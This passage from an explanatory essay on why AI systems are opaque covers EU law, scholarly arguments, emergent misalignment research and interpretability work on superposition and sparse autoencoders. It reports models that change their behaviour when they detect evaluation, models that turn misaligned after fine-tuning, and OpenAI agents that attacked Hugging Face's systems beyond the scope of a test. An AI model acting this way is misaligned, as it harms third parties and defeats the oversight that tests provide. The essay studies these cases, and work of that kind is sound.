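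In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22) that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. She has no automatic right to the algorithm, and sending her a complicated formula would not be enough. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable her to challenge the decision. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that if the company claims the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

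The ruling is aimed at secrecy and technical illiteracy, and it deals sensibly with both. It has less effect on inherent opacity, though more than one might expect. The judges accepted that it might be enough to tell the customer how much different data about her would have changed the result. A company can find that out for any model, however complex, by changing the data and running the model again, as the journalists did in Rotterdam. But a company with a large neural network can't easily provide the "principles" it applied, if that means more than a summary of such experiments.

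The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies more on documentation. Developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, must write down the system's general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, and details of the data and tests. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

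Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training content.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this right. But the right covers only high-risk systems, so if the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027, people probably could not use it before then.

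People in the company know, or could have recorded, nearly everything on these lists. The Act can therefore do a lot to reduce organisational opacity. Disclosure alone can't remove it, because a company can't hand over records it never made.

### "Inscrutable" as an excuse

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly inscrutable and that policymakers should not accept the claim that some systems must be. People build a system for a purpose and decide when it is good enough to use. They must have had reasons for that decision, which others can examine. In his view, critics who say that nobody can understand a system's actions make a category error, because they attribute to a machine what they should attribute to the people who designed, built and deployed it.

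Kroll takes his examples from ordinary commercial software. An advertising company may be unable to say why a particular person saw a particular advert, but it knows that its system makes money, and it could have designed the system to record the reasons for its outputs. A lending model might learn that well-dressed people repay their loans. Developers can see that this is a bad basis for credit without tracing the model's arithmetic, because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. A developer who tested the model properly would reject it.

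Kroll admits that learning methods are hard to understand "at a mechanistic level", but says that the barrier is "illusory" because someone chose to apply those methods without asking what the results should capture. If a system then does harm, he would call it malpractice. Doctors can't foresee every outcome either, and the law still holds them to a standard of care. Kroll sees little value in a right to explanation, because explaining one decision doesn't show how the system treats whole groups. He prefers documented requirements and published tests.

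This argument is strong for most of the cases above. Northpointe chose to keep its weights secret and Rotterdam chose to score people on their romantic history, and neither choice followed from the difficulty of machine learning. Rotterdam could also have investigated a random sample each year to find out whether the scores were any good.

### Who gains from secrecy

Kroll attributes opacity to power and sometimes to laziness. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) describes the incentives in more detail. A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) who can't fully see what the agent is doing, as when a lawyer bills a client by the hour. Cofone and Strandburg treat companies and public bodies that make decisions by algorithm as agents of the public, to varying degrees. Secrecy helps such an agent hide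 bias or careless work, so its reasons for secrecy need scrutiny.

A common reason for keeping a system secret is that people would game it if they knew how it worked. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only when four conditions hold: (1) the system relies on imperfect proxies for what it is meant to measure, (2) people can change the facts it uses, (3) doing so is worth the effort or expense, and (4) the change improves their score without making them more deserving. Most inputs to COMPAS's score for violent reoffending don't meet the second condition, since defendants cannot change their age or their age at first arrest.

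Companies also appeal to trade secrecy, which gives innovators time to earn back their investment before competitors copy them. Cofone and Strandburg find this justification weak when a government designs its own system or has already paid a contractor to develop one. Most secrets in ordinary industry don't last, because rivals can buy a product, take it apart and work out how it was made. They can't do this with a scoring system that a single agency runs on its own computers, so that secret could last indefinitely.

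Their proposal starts with error rates, which a company can publish without revealing its method. Suppose a lender's model turns down 200 of every 1,000 applicants who would have repaid, and accepts only 20 of every 1,000 who will default. Defaults cost the lender money, while wrongful refusals harm the applicants, so the model has a much lower rate of the error that hurts its owner. An imbalance like this, or a large difference in error rates between social groups, would create a presumption in favour of more disclosure, which the lender would have to rebut. The lender could disclose the further information to a regulator or an auditor without revealing it to competitors.

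COMPAS shows that this can work. ProPublica, a news organisation, compared scores with later arrests and found, as Rost reports, that Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as others to get a false high-risk rating. Its reporters did not need the formula. Lending is harder to test this way because nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Rotterdam had the same difficulty with people it never investigated. To measure its wrongful refusals, a lender would have to accept some applicants at random, which it could choose not to do if it preferred not to know.

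### What full access leaves unexplained

Cofone and Strandburg write that people often overstate the importance of technical opacity, because developers can disclose a lot about even the most opaque model. They can, and the low scores on the transparency index suggest that they hold back a lot. But more disclosure would not help engineers who already have everything that could be disclosed.

Kroll's claim that the barrier is illusory goes further, and it doesn't hold for large neural networks. He counts a system as understood if people know what it is for, how they designed it, and how its outputs relate to its inputs. Moonshot AI knows all this about Kimi K3, at least for the inputs it has tried, but it still can't identify the parts of the network that make the model take too much initiative.

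Kroll compares software to aviation, where very complex systems come with firm guarantees. Aircraft engineers start with properties that must always hold, such as a control surface responding whenever the pilot moves the control, and then design parts to ensure them. Engineers can test whether each part does its specified job. Developers can't test Kimi K3's parameters this way, because nobody specified a job for any of them.

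Testing a model from the outside is also less conclusive than it was when Kroll wrote. A lender can test a credit model on past loans that resemble future ones, but a language model has no comparable set of typical inputs because people ask it for almost anything. Rost adds that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to weights and training logs does not solve this. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use. To find out whether a model is responding to the fact that it is being tested, researchers need to know something about what happens inside it.

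Kroll could reply that nobody should use a system for important purposes if they understand it so poorly. That may be right, but a rule about when to use such systems presupposes that some of them are hard to understand. A developer can be guilty of malpractice for releasing a model it doesn't understand and still be truthful about not understanding it.

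## Why building a model does not tell its builders how it works

In most engineering, people know how a thing works because they had to decide how it would work before they could build it. A lock designer can say what each pin is for. Developers of neural networks don't get this knowledge from building, and the reasons fit into a short argument:

1. Developers specify a network's architecture, its training data, its objective (the loss) and the rule that updates its parameters.
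2. None of these specifications states the procedure that the trained parameters carry out.
3. So anyone who wants to know the procedure has to derive it from the parameters or find it by experiment.
4. For models of present size, researchers have done this only in fragments.

Therefore developers cannot, in general, explain the mechanism that produces their models' outputs.

Premise 1 describes ordinary practice: Moonshot AI's engineers chose Kimi K3's design and training data, but not its parameters.

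An algorithm that develops by itself during training is not necessarily unknowable, though some philosophers conclude that it is. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, writes that nobody can know which algorithm a deep network implements, precisely because it develops this way. But gradient descent can find the nine parameters of the two-switch network without anyone having planned them, and a reader can still work out the rule in a minute. Because training produced the procedure, developers don't automatically have an explanation of it. Whether they can get one afterwards depends on how hard the parameters are to read, which is why the argument needs premises 3 and 4.

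### Two true descriptions that leave out the procedure

A common objection to premise 2 is that people already know what a language model does. It multiplies matrices, which are tables of numbers, or it predicts the next word. Both descriptions are true but incomplete, and a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982 makes clear what they leave out. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies this scheme to neural networks.

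Marr held that an information-processing machine must be described at three levels. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The implementation level covers how a physical system carries out those steps. The two small networks that solve the two-switch problem differ in an interesting way at only one of these levels.

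| Level | Network with a "both" detector | Network with two one-sided detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Output 1 when exactly one switch is on | The same |
| Algorithmic | Count the switches, then subtract 2 if both are on | Check for "only the first" and "only the second", then add the results |
| Implementation | Multiply, add, turn negatives into zero | The same operations with different numbers |

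"It predicts the next word" belongs in the top row and "it multiplies matrices" in the bottom row. Someone who knew only those two things about a language model could not say how it adds 36 and 59. The model might work through the digits and carry the one, or it might have memorised many sums, and in both cases it would be multiplying matrices and predicting the next word. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that people know essentially everything there is to know formally about the implementation level of a neural network, and that the understanding researchers lack is at the levels above it.

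Even at the computational level, next-word prediction is only a partial answer, because it describes what the first stage of training rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), points out that such an objective often captures only part of what developers want, a product that gives accurate and helpful answers. Nobody can infer from the objective how the finished model will behave where the objective differs from what developers want.

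Premise 2 needs one qualification, which is that the architecture fixes some of the procedure. An image classifier that applies the same weights across a whole picture will treat a cat in the left corner much like a cat in the right corner, and its designers can explain why. Moonshot AI's engineers also decided how many of Kimi K3's blocks handle each token, but they did not decide what any block does.

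A model's parameters and architecture together arguably state its procedure, since a computer can run the model from them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would reply that understanding involves compression. A person who understands a pendulum can reproduce a long list of measurements from just an equation and a starting position. A list of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters is too long to count as such a compression. Being short is also not enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't help anyone understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit they are assuming that networks which handle new cases well contain procedures people could grasp, a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

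### Whether a record of training could supply the explanation

Developers also have the history of how training produced the finished parameters, which Premise 3 may seem to overlook. A complete record would include the starting weights, the order of the data and the value of every parameter after every step. For Kimi K3, the parameter values would amount to trillions of numbers per step.

Such a record would show exactly how each parameter got its value, but not what procedure the parameters carry out. Søgaard, who defined inference and training opacity, imagines two networks with identical parameters. Network A got them through training, and network B got them by chance at random initialisation, without having seen any data. This is extremely unlikely but possible. A and B do the same calculations, so they must be equally hard to explain, and B has no training history that could explain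 it. The explanation of how A works must therefore lie in its parameters. The record can at most give researchers hints about what to look for.

It is also hard to learn how a model works from its training. Stein and Raidl compare training to complex systems in nature and find three features that limit understanding of both.

The first reason is sensitivity to the starting point. Stein and Raidl illustrate this with a rule from biology for population size, which multiplies x by 1 − x and then by 4. After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 leads to 0.530, while 0.52 leads to 0.996. The rule fits on one line, but knowing it doesn't let anyone guess the tenth value. They also cite experiments on neural networks. In experiments from 2010, two ways of drawing the initial weights led to test errors up to 12 percent apart. In experiments from 2015, a network trained successfully with one way of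 drawing them and not at all with another.

The comparison with the population rule is loose, though. Those experiments changed the recipe for drawing random weights, and Stein and Raidl themselves think the recipe matters more than the exact values drawn. Engineers can settle on a recipe that works, but according to Stein and Raidl they often do so by guessing, because they have few principles to guide them.

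Feedback between weights is another obstacle. In the two-switch network, when v was the only weight that moved, the slope of the loss was 2 × (2 + v). If the weight on h1, called u, also moves, then with both switches on the slope for v is 2 × (2u + v) and the slope for u is 4 × (2u + v), so each weight's next step depends on the other's current value. For example, when v is −1, the slope for v is 2 if u has stayed at 1, but 2.8 if u has moved to 1.2. In a large network, every step of every weight can depend on all the others.

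Stein and Raidl suspect that this is why nobody has a workable theory of how individual weights move in a realistic network. Researchers instead run experiments and generalise from them, which is risky. Stein and Raidl cite a 2024 critique by Herrmann and colleagues, who found that machine-learning experiments are often biased towards the result their authors hope for, that key concepts are poorly defined, and that some findings have failed to replicate.

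Training is also sensitive to the data. In a 2017 experiment, researchers altered one training image too slightly for a person to notice, and the retrained network gave different answers on 16 of 30 test images. The order of the data can matter too. In 2009, a group trained a network to sort shapes, starting with simple ones such as squares and circles and then switching to more varied ones. How well the network handled new shapes depended on when they switched.

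Stein and Raidl accept that the learning algorithm, the settings, the data and the code together represent training exactly. But researchers lack what they call pragmatic understanding, the ability to say roughly how training will go without running it. Stein and Raidl also think that some of this opacity may be impossible to remove.

Søgaard has a simpler argument, based on the order of the training data. A neural network changes after every small batch of examples, so its final parameters depend on the order of the batches. He thinks this is enough to make training opaque, even in a network with two parameters, because thousands or millions of examples have adjusted each parameter in a random order that nobody recorded. Order makes no difference to standard methods for building a decision tree, which calculate each question from the whole data set. He also makes an exception for other methods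 that guarantee the same result in any order, such as ID5R, which builds a decision tree one record at a time.

This argument depends on the words "nobody kept". If an engineer stores the order, she can rerun the training of a two-parameter network and watch both numbers change. Søgaard grants that a network's history is inaccessible only when the record is missing. For small networks, then, his training opacity seems to be a problem that better record-keeping would solve. The difficulty that Stein and Raidl describe would remain even if the engineer kept perfect records.

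### Which property makes a network hard to explain

Writers have blamed several properties of neural networks for making their parameters hard to read, and Søgaard devised a test to find out which ones are responsible. He starts with a model that everyone considers transparent, adds one property, and asks whether experts could still explain the result. His starting models are a small decision tree and a small naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each piece of evidence separately and combines the results into a probability.

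| Property added | Enough for inference opacity? | Enough for training opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuous values | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Latent variables | No | No |
| Incremental training | No | Yes, unless the order of the data cannot affect the result |

Size makes inference hard to follow. A naive Bayes classifier might judge a 50-word film review to be positive because it contains four positive words and two negative ones. A person can follow that reasoning, but not a verdict that depends on thousands of words, even though the arithmetic is the same. The classifier stays training-transparent at any size, however, because each of its numbers is a simple statistic, such as how often a word occurs in positive reviews.

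Continuous values are harmless on this test because naive Bayes already works with probabilities, and people find small versions clear.

Whether nonlinearity makes a model opaque is more contested. The philosopher John Zerilli holds that people can understand a huge linear model piece by piece, even if nobody can take in the whole, and that nonlinear networks lose this advantage. Søgaard replies with a tiny program that prints "confident" when a probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. The program is nonlinear, yet anyone can understand it. The nonlinear function max(0, z) is no harder to understand than an income tax that starts above a threshold.

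Latent variables, such as h1 and h2 in the two-switch network, are internal quantities that correspond to nothing in the input. Søgaard compares them to mass, which a program could calculate from volume and density. A decision tree that used mass would be no more mysterious than one that used volume and density.

One objection is that these properties might cause opacity only in combination. Søgaard replies that some deep networks lack one or more of them, and that other methods combine size, latent variables and incremental training without a reputation for opacity. His example is the online random forest, a collection of decision trees that grow as data arrive. He also knows of no small model that is inference-opaque, whatever its other properties, and proposes as a bold hypothesis that none exist.

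The two-switch network supports Søgaard's view. It has continuous weights, nonlinear units and latent variables, and gradient descent could have trained it, yet it is easy to explain. But small models are a poor test of whether latent variables and size interact. The forest doesn't help much either, since a large one is opaque by his own finding about size. The objection is most plausible for large models, where latent variables make the size harder for a person to handle. A regulator can search a million-branch tree by the names in its questions, but Kimi K3's internal quantities have no names. Søgaard is probably right that size alone is enough to make a model opaque, but it doesn't follow that only size makes a large network harder to explain than a large tree.

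### How much of the procedure researchers have found

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known estimate of progress in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He writes that his company's researchers had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Features are properties of the input that the network represents internally, and they are hard to find because networks represent more of them in a layer than it has neurons. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, 30 million is at most 3 percent of the total. Researchers had traced only a small number of the several million circuits they expected to exist, which are groups of features that carry out a step of a task.

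These figures are rough because the totals are Amodei's guesses. Even a researcher who had listed every feature would still have to work out how the features interact. The figures do support the word "fragments" in premise 4, and later work has not made that word outdated. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to late 2025, write that current techniques need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who misuse them.

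### Surprises

If developers knew the procedures inside their models, they could often predict what a change in training would do. A series of experiments that began in 2025 shows how badly such predictions can go wrong.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, meaning that they trained finished models further on a small, specialised set of examples. Each example answered a programming request with code that contained security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in an open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment, where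 "misaligned" means that a model acts against its developers' intentions.

Later experiments confirm the effect but give different results on how common it is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and measured more misalignment on all six of their tests. The increase was 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and 13.4 on their own general test. They then trained twelve open-weight models twice each, with different random seeds. Only two, the very large DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed a significant effect both times.

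*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that four families of models, two from OpenAI and two large ones from the Qwen series, all became less aligned after training on insecure code. The researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times. Training on subjects other than programming can also cause misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports examples. Each gave 1,344 answers to questions outside its own field, and between 26.8 and 34.5 percent of the answers were misaligned.

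At the other extreme, Dickson's 2025 study of open-weight models, summarised in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), found misalignment in well under 1 percent of answers. That was still about ten times the rate before fine-tuning. The models also became significantly worse after training on the "educational" examples, which were supposed to be harmless.

The architectures of the open-weight models were public, and the researchers had chosen the fine-tuning examples and the method themselves, but they still had to train the models to learn which ones would be affected. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), however, found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. They discovered this by looking inside models and running experiments,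 as we would expect from premise 3.

Surprise is weaker evidence of opacity than it may seem, because someone can know the population rule completely and still be surprised by its tenth value. The experimenters were also mostly studying models that other companies had built, and they had no access to GPT-4o's weights.

In a case from July 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, OpenAI agents working on a coding test attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, although one of them had noted that this was outside the intended scope. Investigators learned this from reasoning the agents had written down as they worked. There was so much of it that the investigators gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". Poor security may have been part of the failure. But the investigators had to infer why the agents did it from what the agents had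 done and written, and nobody had a description of the procedure in the models' weights to check that evidence against.

### What developers and officials admit

People who build these systems have become fairly open about the problem. Amodei writes that outsiders are often, and rightly, alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". When a model summarises a financial document, he says, its developers have no precise idea why it chooses one word over another. He compares training to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the species and puts up a trellis but can't predict the exact shape. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the same comparison to Axios, saying "you're sort of growing it".

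Amodei has an interest in saying this. In his essay he calls for more work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, and he hopes Anthropic's lead in it will become a commercial advantage. But a company doesn't obviously gain by telling customers it can't explain its product, and people with other interests agree with him. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report calls the inner workings of models "poorly understood" and says researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output.

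Journalists also quote statements alongside these that address other issues. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in September 2026, shortly before his company released GPT-6 Astra, that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". He meant the effects of increasingly capable AI, and one could say the same of a technology whose workings are fully understood. A statement that week from Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its safety methods, was more relevant. He wrote that checking models for misalignment "is starting to get really hard" and that researchers would need new techniques to keep up, such as ones based on interpretability.

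## Whether the parts of a network have meanings people can read

Training doesn't name the parts of a network the way programmers name their variables. Each neuron has only a position, such as 4e:55, which is neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014.

To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually run many images through the network, pick out the ones that activate the neuron most, and look for what they have in common. This works well for some neurons. *Curve Detectors*, a study of one family of neurons in InceptionV1, describes neurons that respond to curves and together cover every orientation. The researchers also looked at images that activated these neurons only weakly, and concluded that any second function would have to be rare.

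Chris Olah and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* (2020) that neuron 4e:55 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. An engineer can't tell from a high activation of 4e:55 alone whether the network has registered a cat or a car.

Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The same year, a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations of the neurons in the older GPT-2 XL, and tested how well each explanation predicted the neuron's activations. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activations for only 5,203 of about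 307,000 neurons, or 1.7 percent.

### Five features in two dimensions

For several years the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons was superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has neurons by letting features share neurons. Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to draw. Their toy network takes a list of features, x, squeezes it into a shorter list and tries to rebuild the original:

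x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights that turns, say, five features into two numbers. Wᵀ, the same table with its rows and columns swapped, turns the two numbers back into five. b is a list of biases, and ReLU is the function max(0, z) from the two-switch network. Training adjusts W and b to make x' as close to x as possible.

Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, so each feature can be drawn as its own arrow from the centre of the sheet. Two arrows can be at right angles, and then neither feature interferes with the other. Five arrows can't all be at right angles to one another, but they can be evenly spaced, pointing to the corners of a pentagon with 72 degrees between neighbours.

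Features A to E are in order around the pentagon, and each has an arrow of length 1. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the point lies along that feature's arrow. If only A is present, with a strength of 1, the reading for A is 1. The readings for its neighbours, B and E, are cos 72° = 0.31. The readings for C and D are cos 144° = −0.81, which ReLU turns into zero. Adding a bias of −0.31 to every reading removes the false signals for B and E. It also lowers the reading for A to 0.69, but the network can correct this with slightly longer arrows and an adjusted bias.

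The trouble starts when two features occur together. These are the outputs with arrows of length 1:

| Features present | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Features A and B can be active together without a problem, but A and C almost cancel out, and the network's output then indicates B, which isn't there. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an invented example of the same risk, in which "dog" and "heart" are active at once and their combined activity might register as "apple".

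Such mix-ups matter little if features are rare. Suppose each of the five is present in 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more then occur together in only about one input in a thousand. A network that used its two dimensions for A and B alone would miss something in about 3 percent of inputs, thirty times as often. But if each feature were present half the time, two or more would occur together in 81 percent of inputs, and sharing dimensions would work poorly. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in trained toy networks, which represented only the two most important features when features were common and arranged all five in the pentagon when they were rare.

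Most features that a text can have are rare. For example, few texts mention cats, and fewer are in Korean. A layer with thousands of dimensions also has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. So it was reasonable to expect a lot of superposition in real networks.

It would also explain polysemantic neurons. If the two numbers in the toy network are the activations of two neurons, and A's arrow lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron's activation is 1 for A and 0.31 for both B and E. A researcher who collected the inputs that activate it would find three unrelated things among them.

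Neurons can be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives three, the simplest of which involves two features and two neurons. One feature raises both neurons' activations, while the other raises the first neuron's and lowers the second's. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The cat-and-car neuron therefore does not prove superposition, though many researchers treated it as good evidence.

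### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that cut across neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. The tool most of them chose is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. The model card *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* gives the calculation for one of them in a few lines of code. The full procedure goes like this:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activations at one layer. In this case that gives 4,096 numbers for each token.
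2. The encoder subtracts a bias from these numbers, multiplies them by a table of weights and applies ReLU. The result is a list of 16,384 numbers, four times as long as the original.
3. The decoder multiplies the long list by a second table and adds the bias back, which gives a reconstruction of the 4,096 activations.
4. Training adjusts both tables to reduce a loss, usually the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the 16,384 numbers.

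The second part of the loss is the sparsity penalty, and people set its strength by choosing λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy the 4,096 activations into 16,384 numbers in endless ways, most of them meaningless. The penalty makes it rebuild each set of activations from a few non-zero entries, which it does best by giving each recurring pattern its own entry. Researchers then collect the texts that activate each entry and use them to label it, as they did with neurons.

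In 2023, Anthropic's researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and statements about nutrition. A human rater who didn't know which were which found the features far easier to interpret than the neurons. The 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet that Amodei mentions came from the same method. When the company strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

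*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied autoencoders to the network where the problem of polysemantic neurons first came up. The autoencoders split some of these neurons into simpler features. They also revealed detectors for curves at orientations that no single neuron seemed to cover.

### Why researchers began to doubt the method

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried using autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' messages, and published negative results in March 2025. A probe, a small model trained to read one piece of information from the activations, worked better on the raw activations than on the autoencoder's features. The team then gave autoencoder research a lower priority. The result removes one of the better reasons for believing that the autoencoder had found the units the model uses. The features could still be meaningful, because a method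 can be useful for exploring a model even if it is a poor detector.

In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The resulting features scored about as well on common measures of interpretability as features from trained models. One explanation they consider is that the text already has interpretable structure and a random network mostly preserves it. If so, an autoencoder could find a "Korean" feature in a network that has never learned any Korean. They accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but a readable label isn't enough to show that a particular feature does.

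Autoencoders also fail to capture part of a model's activations. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI built one with 16 million entries for GPT-4 and replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. The model's performance fell to that of one trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power. Claflin's *Feature Integration Spaces* describes a similar problem, in which autoencoders reconstruct activations accurately but still cause serious errors in behaviour. Nobody can say in general what the missing part does. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's suggestion that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

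A network's features need not match human concepts, so even a perfect autoencoder that listed every feature might leave many of them unexplained. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that the superposition hypothesis could be entirely true even if people could not interpret many of the features.

Researchers still use autoencoders. In June 2026 Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, listed autoencoders for recent open-weight families such as Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3, including a set from Alibaba. But Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* now carries a notice, dated February 2026, that the company has retired its autoencoder demo and programming interface.

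In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 conference paper, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a language model's own neurons were as sparse a set of units as an autoencoder's features. If that is right, the autoencoder may not be worth the errors it introduces.

### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, published a much bolder version of this idea in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He was arguing against his own earlier work, since he had co-written *Zoom In* and started the OpenAI project behind the 1.7 percent figure. He says that he and others misread the classic evidence for superposition, but he calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

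He begins with the pictures that had made the cat-and-car neuron famous. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes him as saying that he wondered for a few seconds what one thing the neuron might be detecting, then saw that it was a V shape. A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle are both pointed. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains also activate the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for foxes but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

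"V shape" is a better description of the neuron than "cats and cars" because it covers cases that the old description would not have predicted, but it is less useful for telling whether the network has seen a cat. Head Topics reports that a 30 October revision to the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

Cammarata withdraws a second example. In *Zoom In*, he and Olah had described a car feature that seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons, as if stored there for later layers to read. He now says that no later part of the network reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit that would serve as an example.

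Cammarata's best evidence is an experiment on InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that anyone could interpret. He retrained the network with architectural improvements that other engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret. If the network had mixed unrelated things because it had too few neurons, this change should not have fixed the problem, since it added none. He then trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. He says the small ones did not mix unrelated concepts but had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had many for particular kinds of car.

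An image classifier is an easy case, though. It has a limited set of categories to tell apart and may have enough neurons to give each feature its own. A language model has to deal with nearly everything people write about, so the pressure for features to share neurons should be much greater.

### How Cammarata reads a language model

Cammarata considers five causes of polysemanticity, thezvi reports, and superposition is one of them. Researchers may also have poor tools or poor explanations based on them, or the network may have learned badly. The remaining cause is what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related offshoots during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then detected "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated meanings.

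Cammarata studies neurons and their connections directly, follows data through them, and uses AI agents to run many experiments that test the explanations. Much of the work is examining apparent exceptions more closely. One neuron in a large language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on web addresses encoded in Base64. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr". Another neuron responded to the *Titanic* and seemed to have other, unrelated functions, until he noticed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". His tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding words.

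In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job. A neuron's activation in such models can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. About 7 percent of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3. For GPT-2 XL, according to Hindustan Times, he now thinks that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

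A sample of 500 keeps the sampling error to about 4 percentage points, but the definition of "one meaning" is a bigger problem. The 2023 team counted a neuron as explained if a short description captured more than half the variation in its activations, whereas the new figure includes neurons that seem to be mainly about one thing. A neuron can easily pass the second test and fail the first. thezvi therefore warns that the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent is not a like-for-like comparison, and the two figures also come from different models.

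Cammarata also says that his own figure for the share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it, and on what he counts as one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him. Cammarata writes that a single score matters little, and that he put one back in because early readers felt lost without it.

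He also argues that explaining one neuron makes its neighbours easier to explain, because it limits what they could be doing, as in a crossword. He concludes from this that reading neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs, though he calls the conclusion highly speculative.

### The replies

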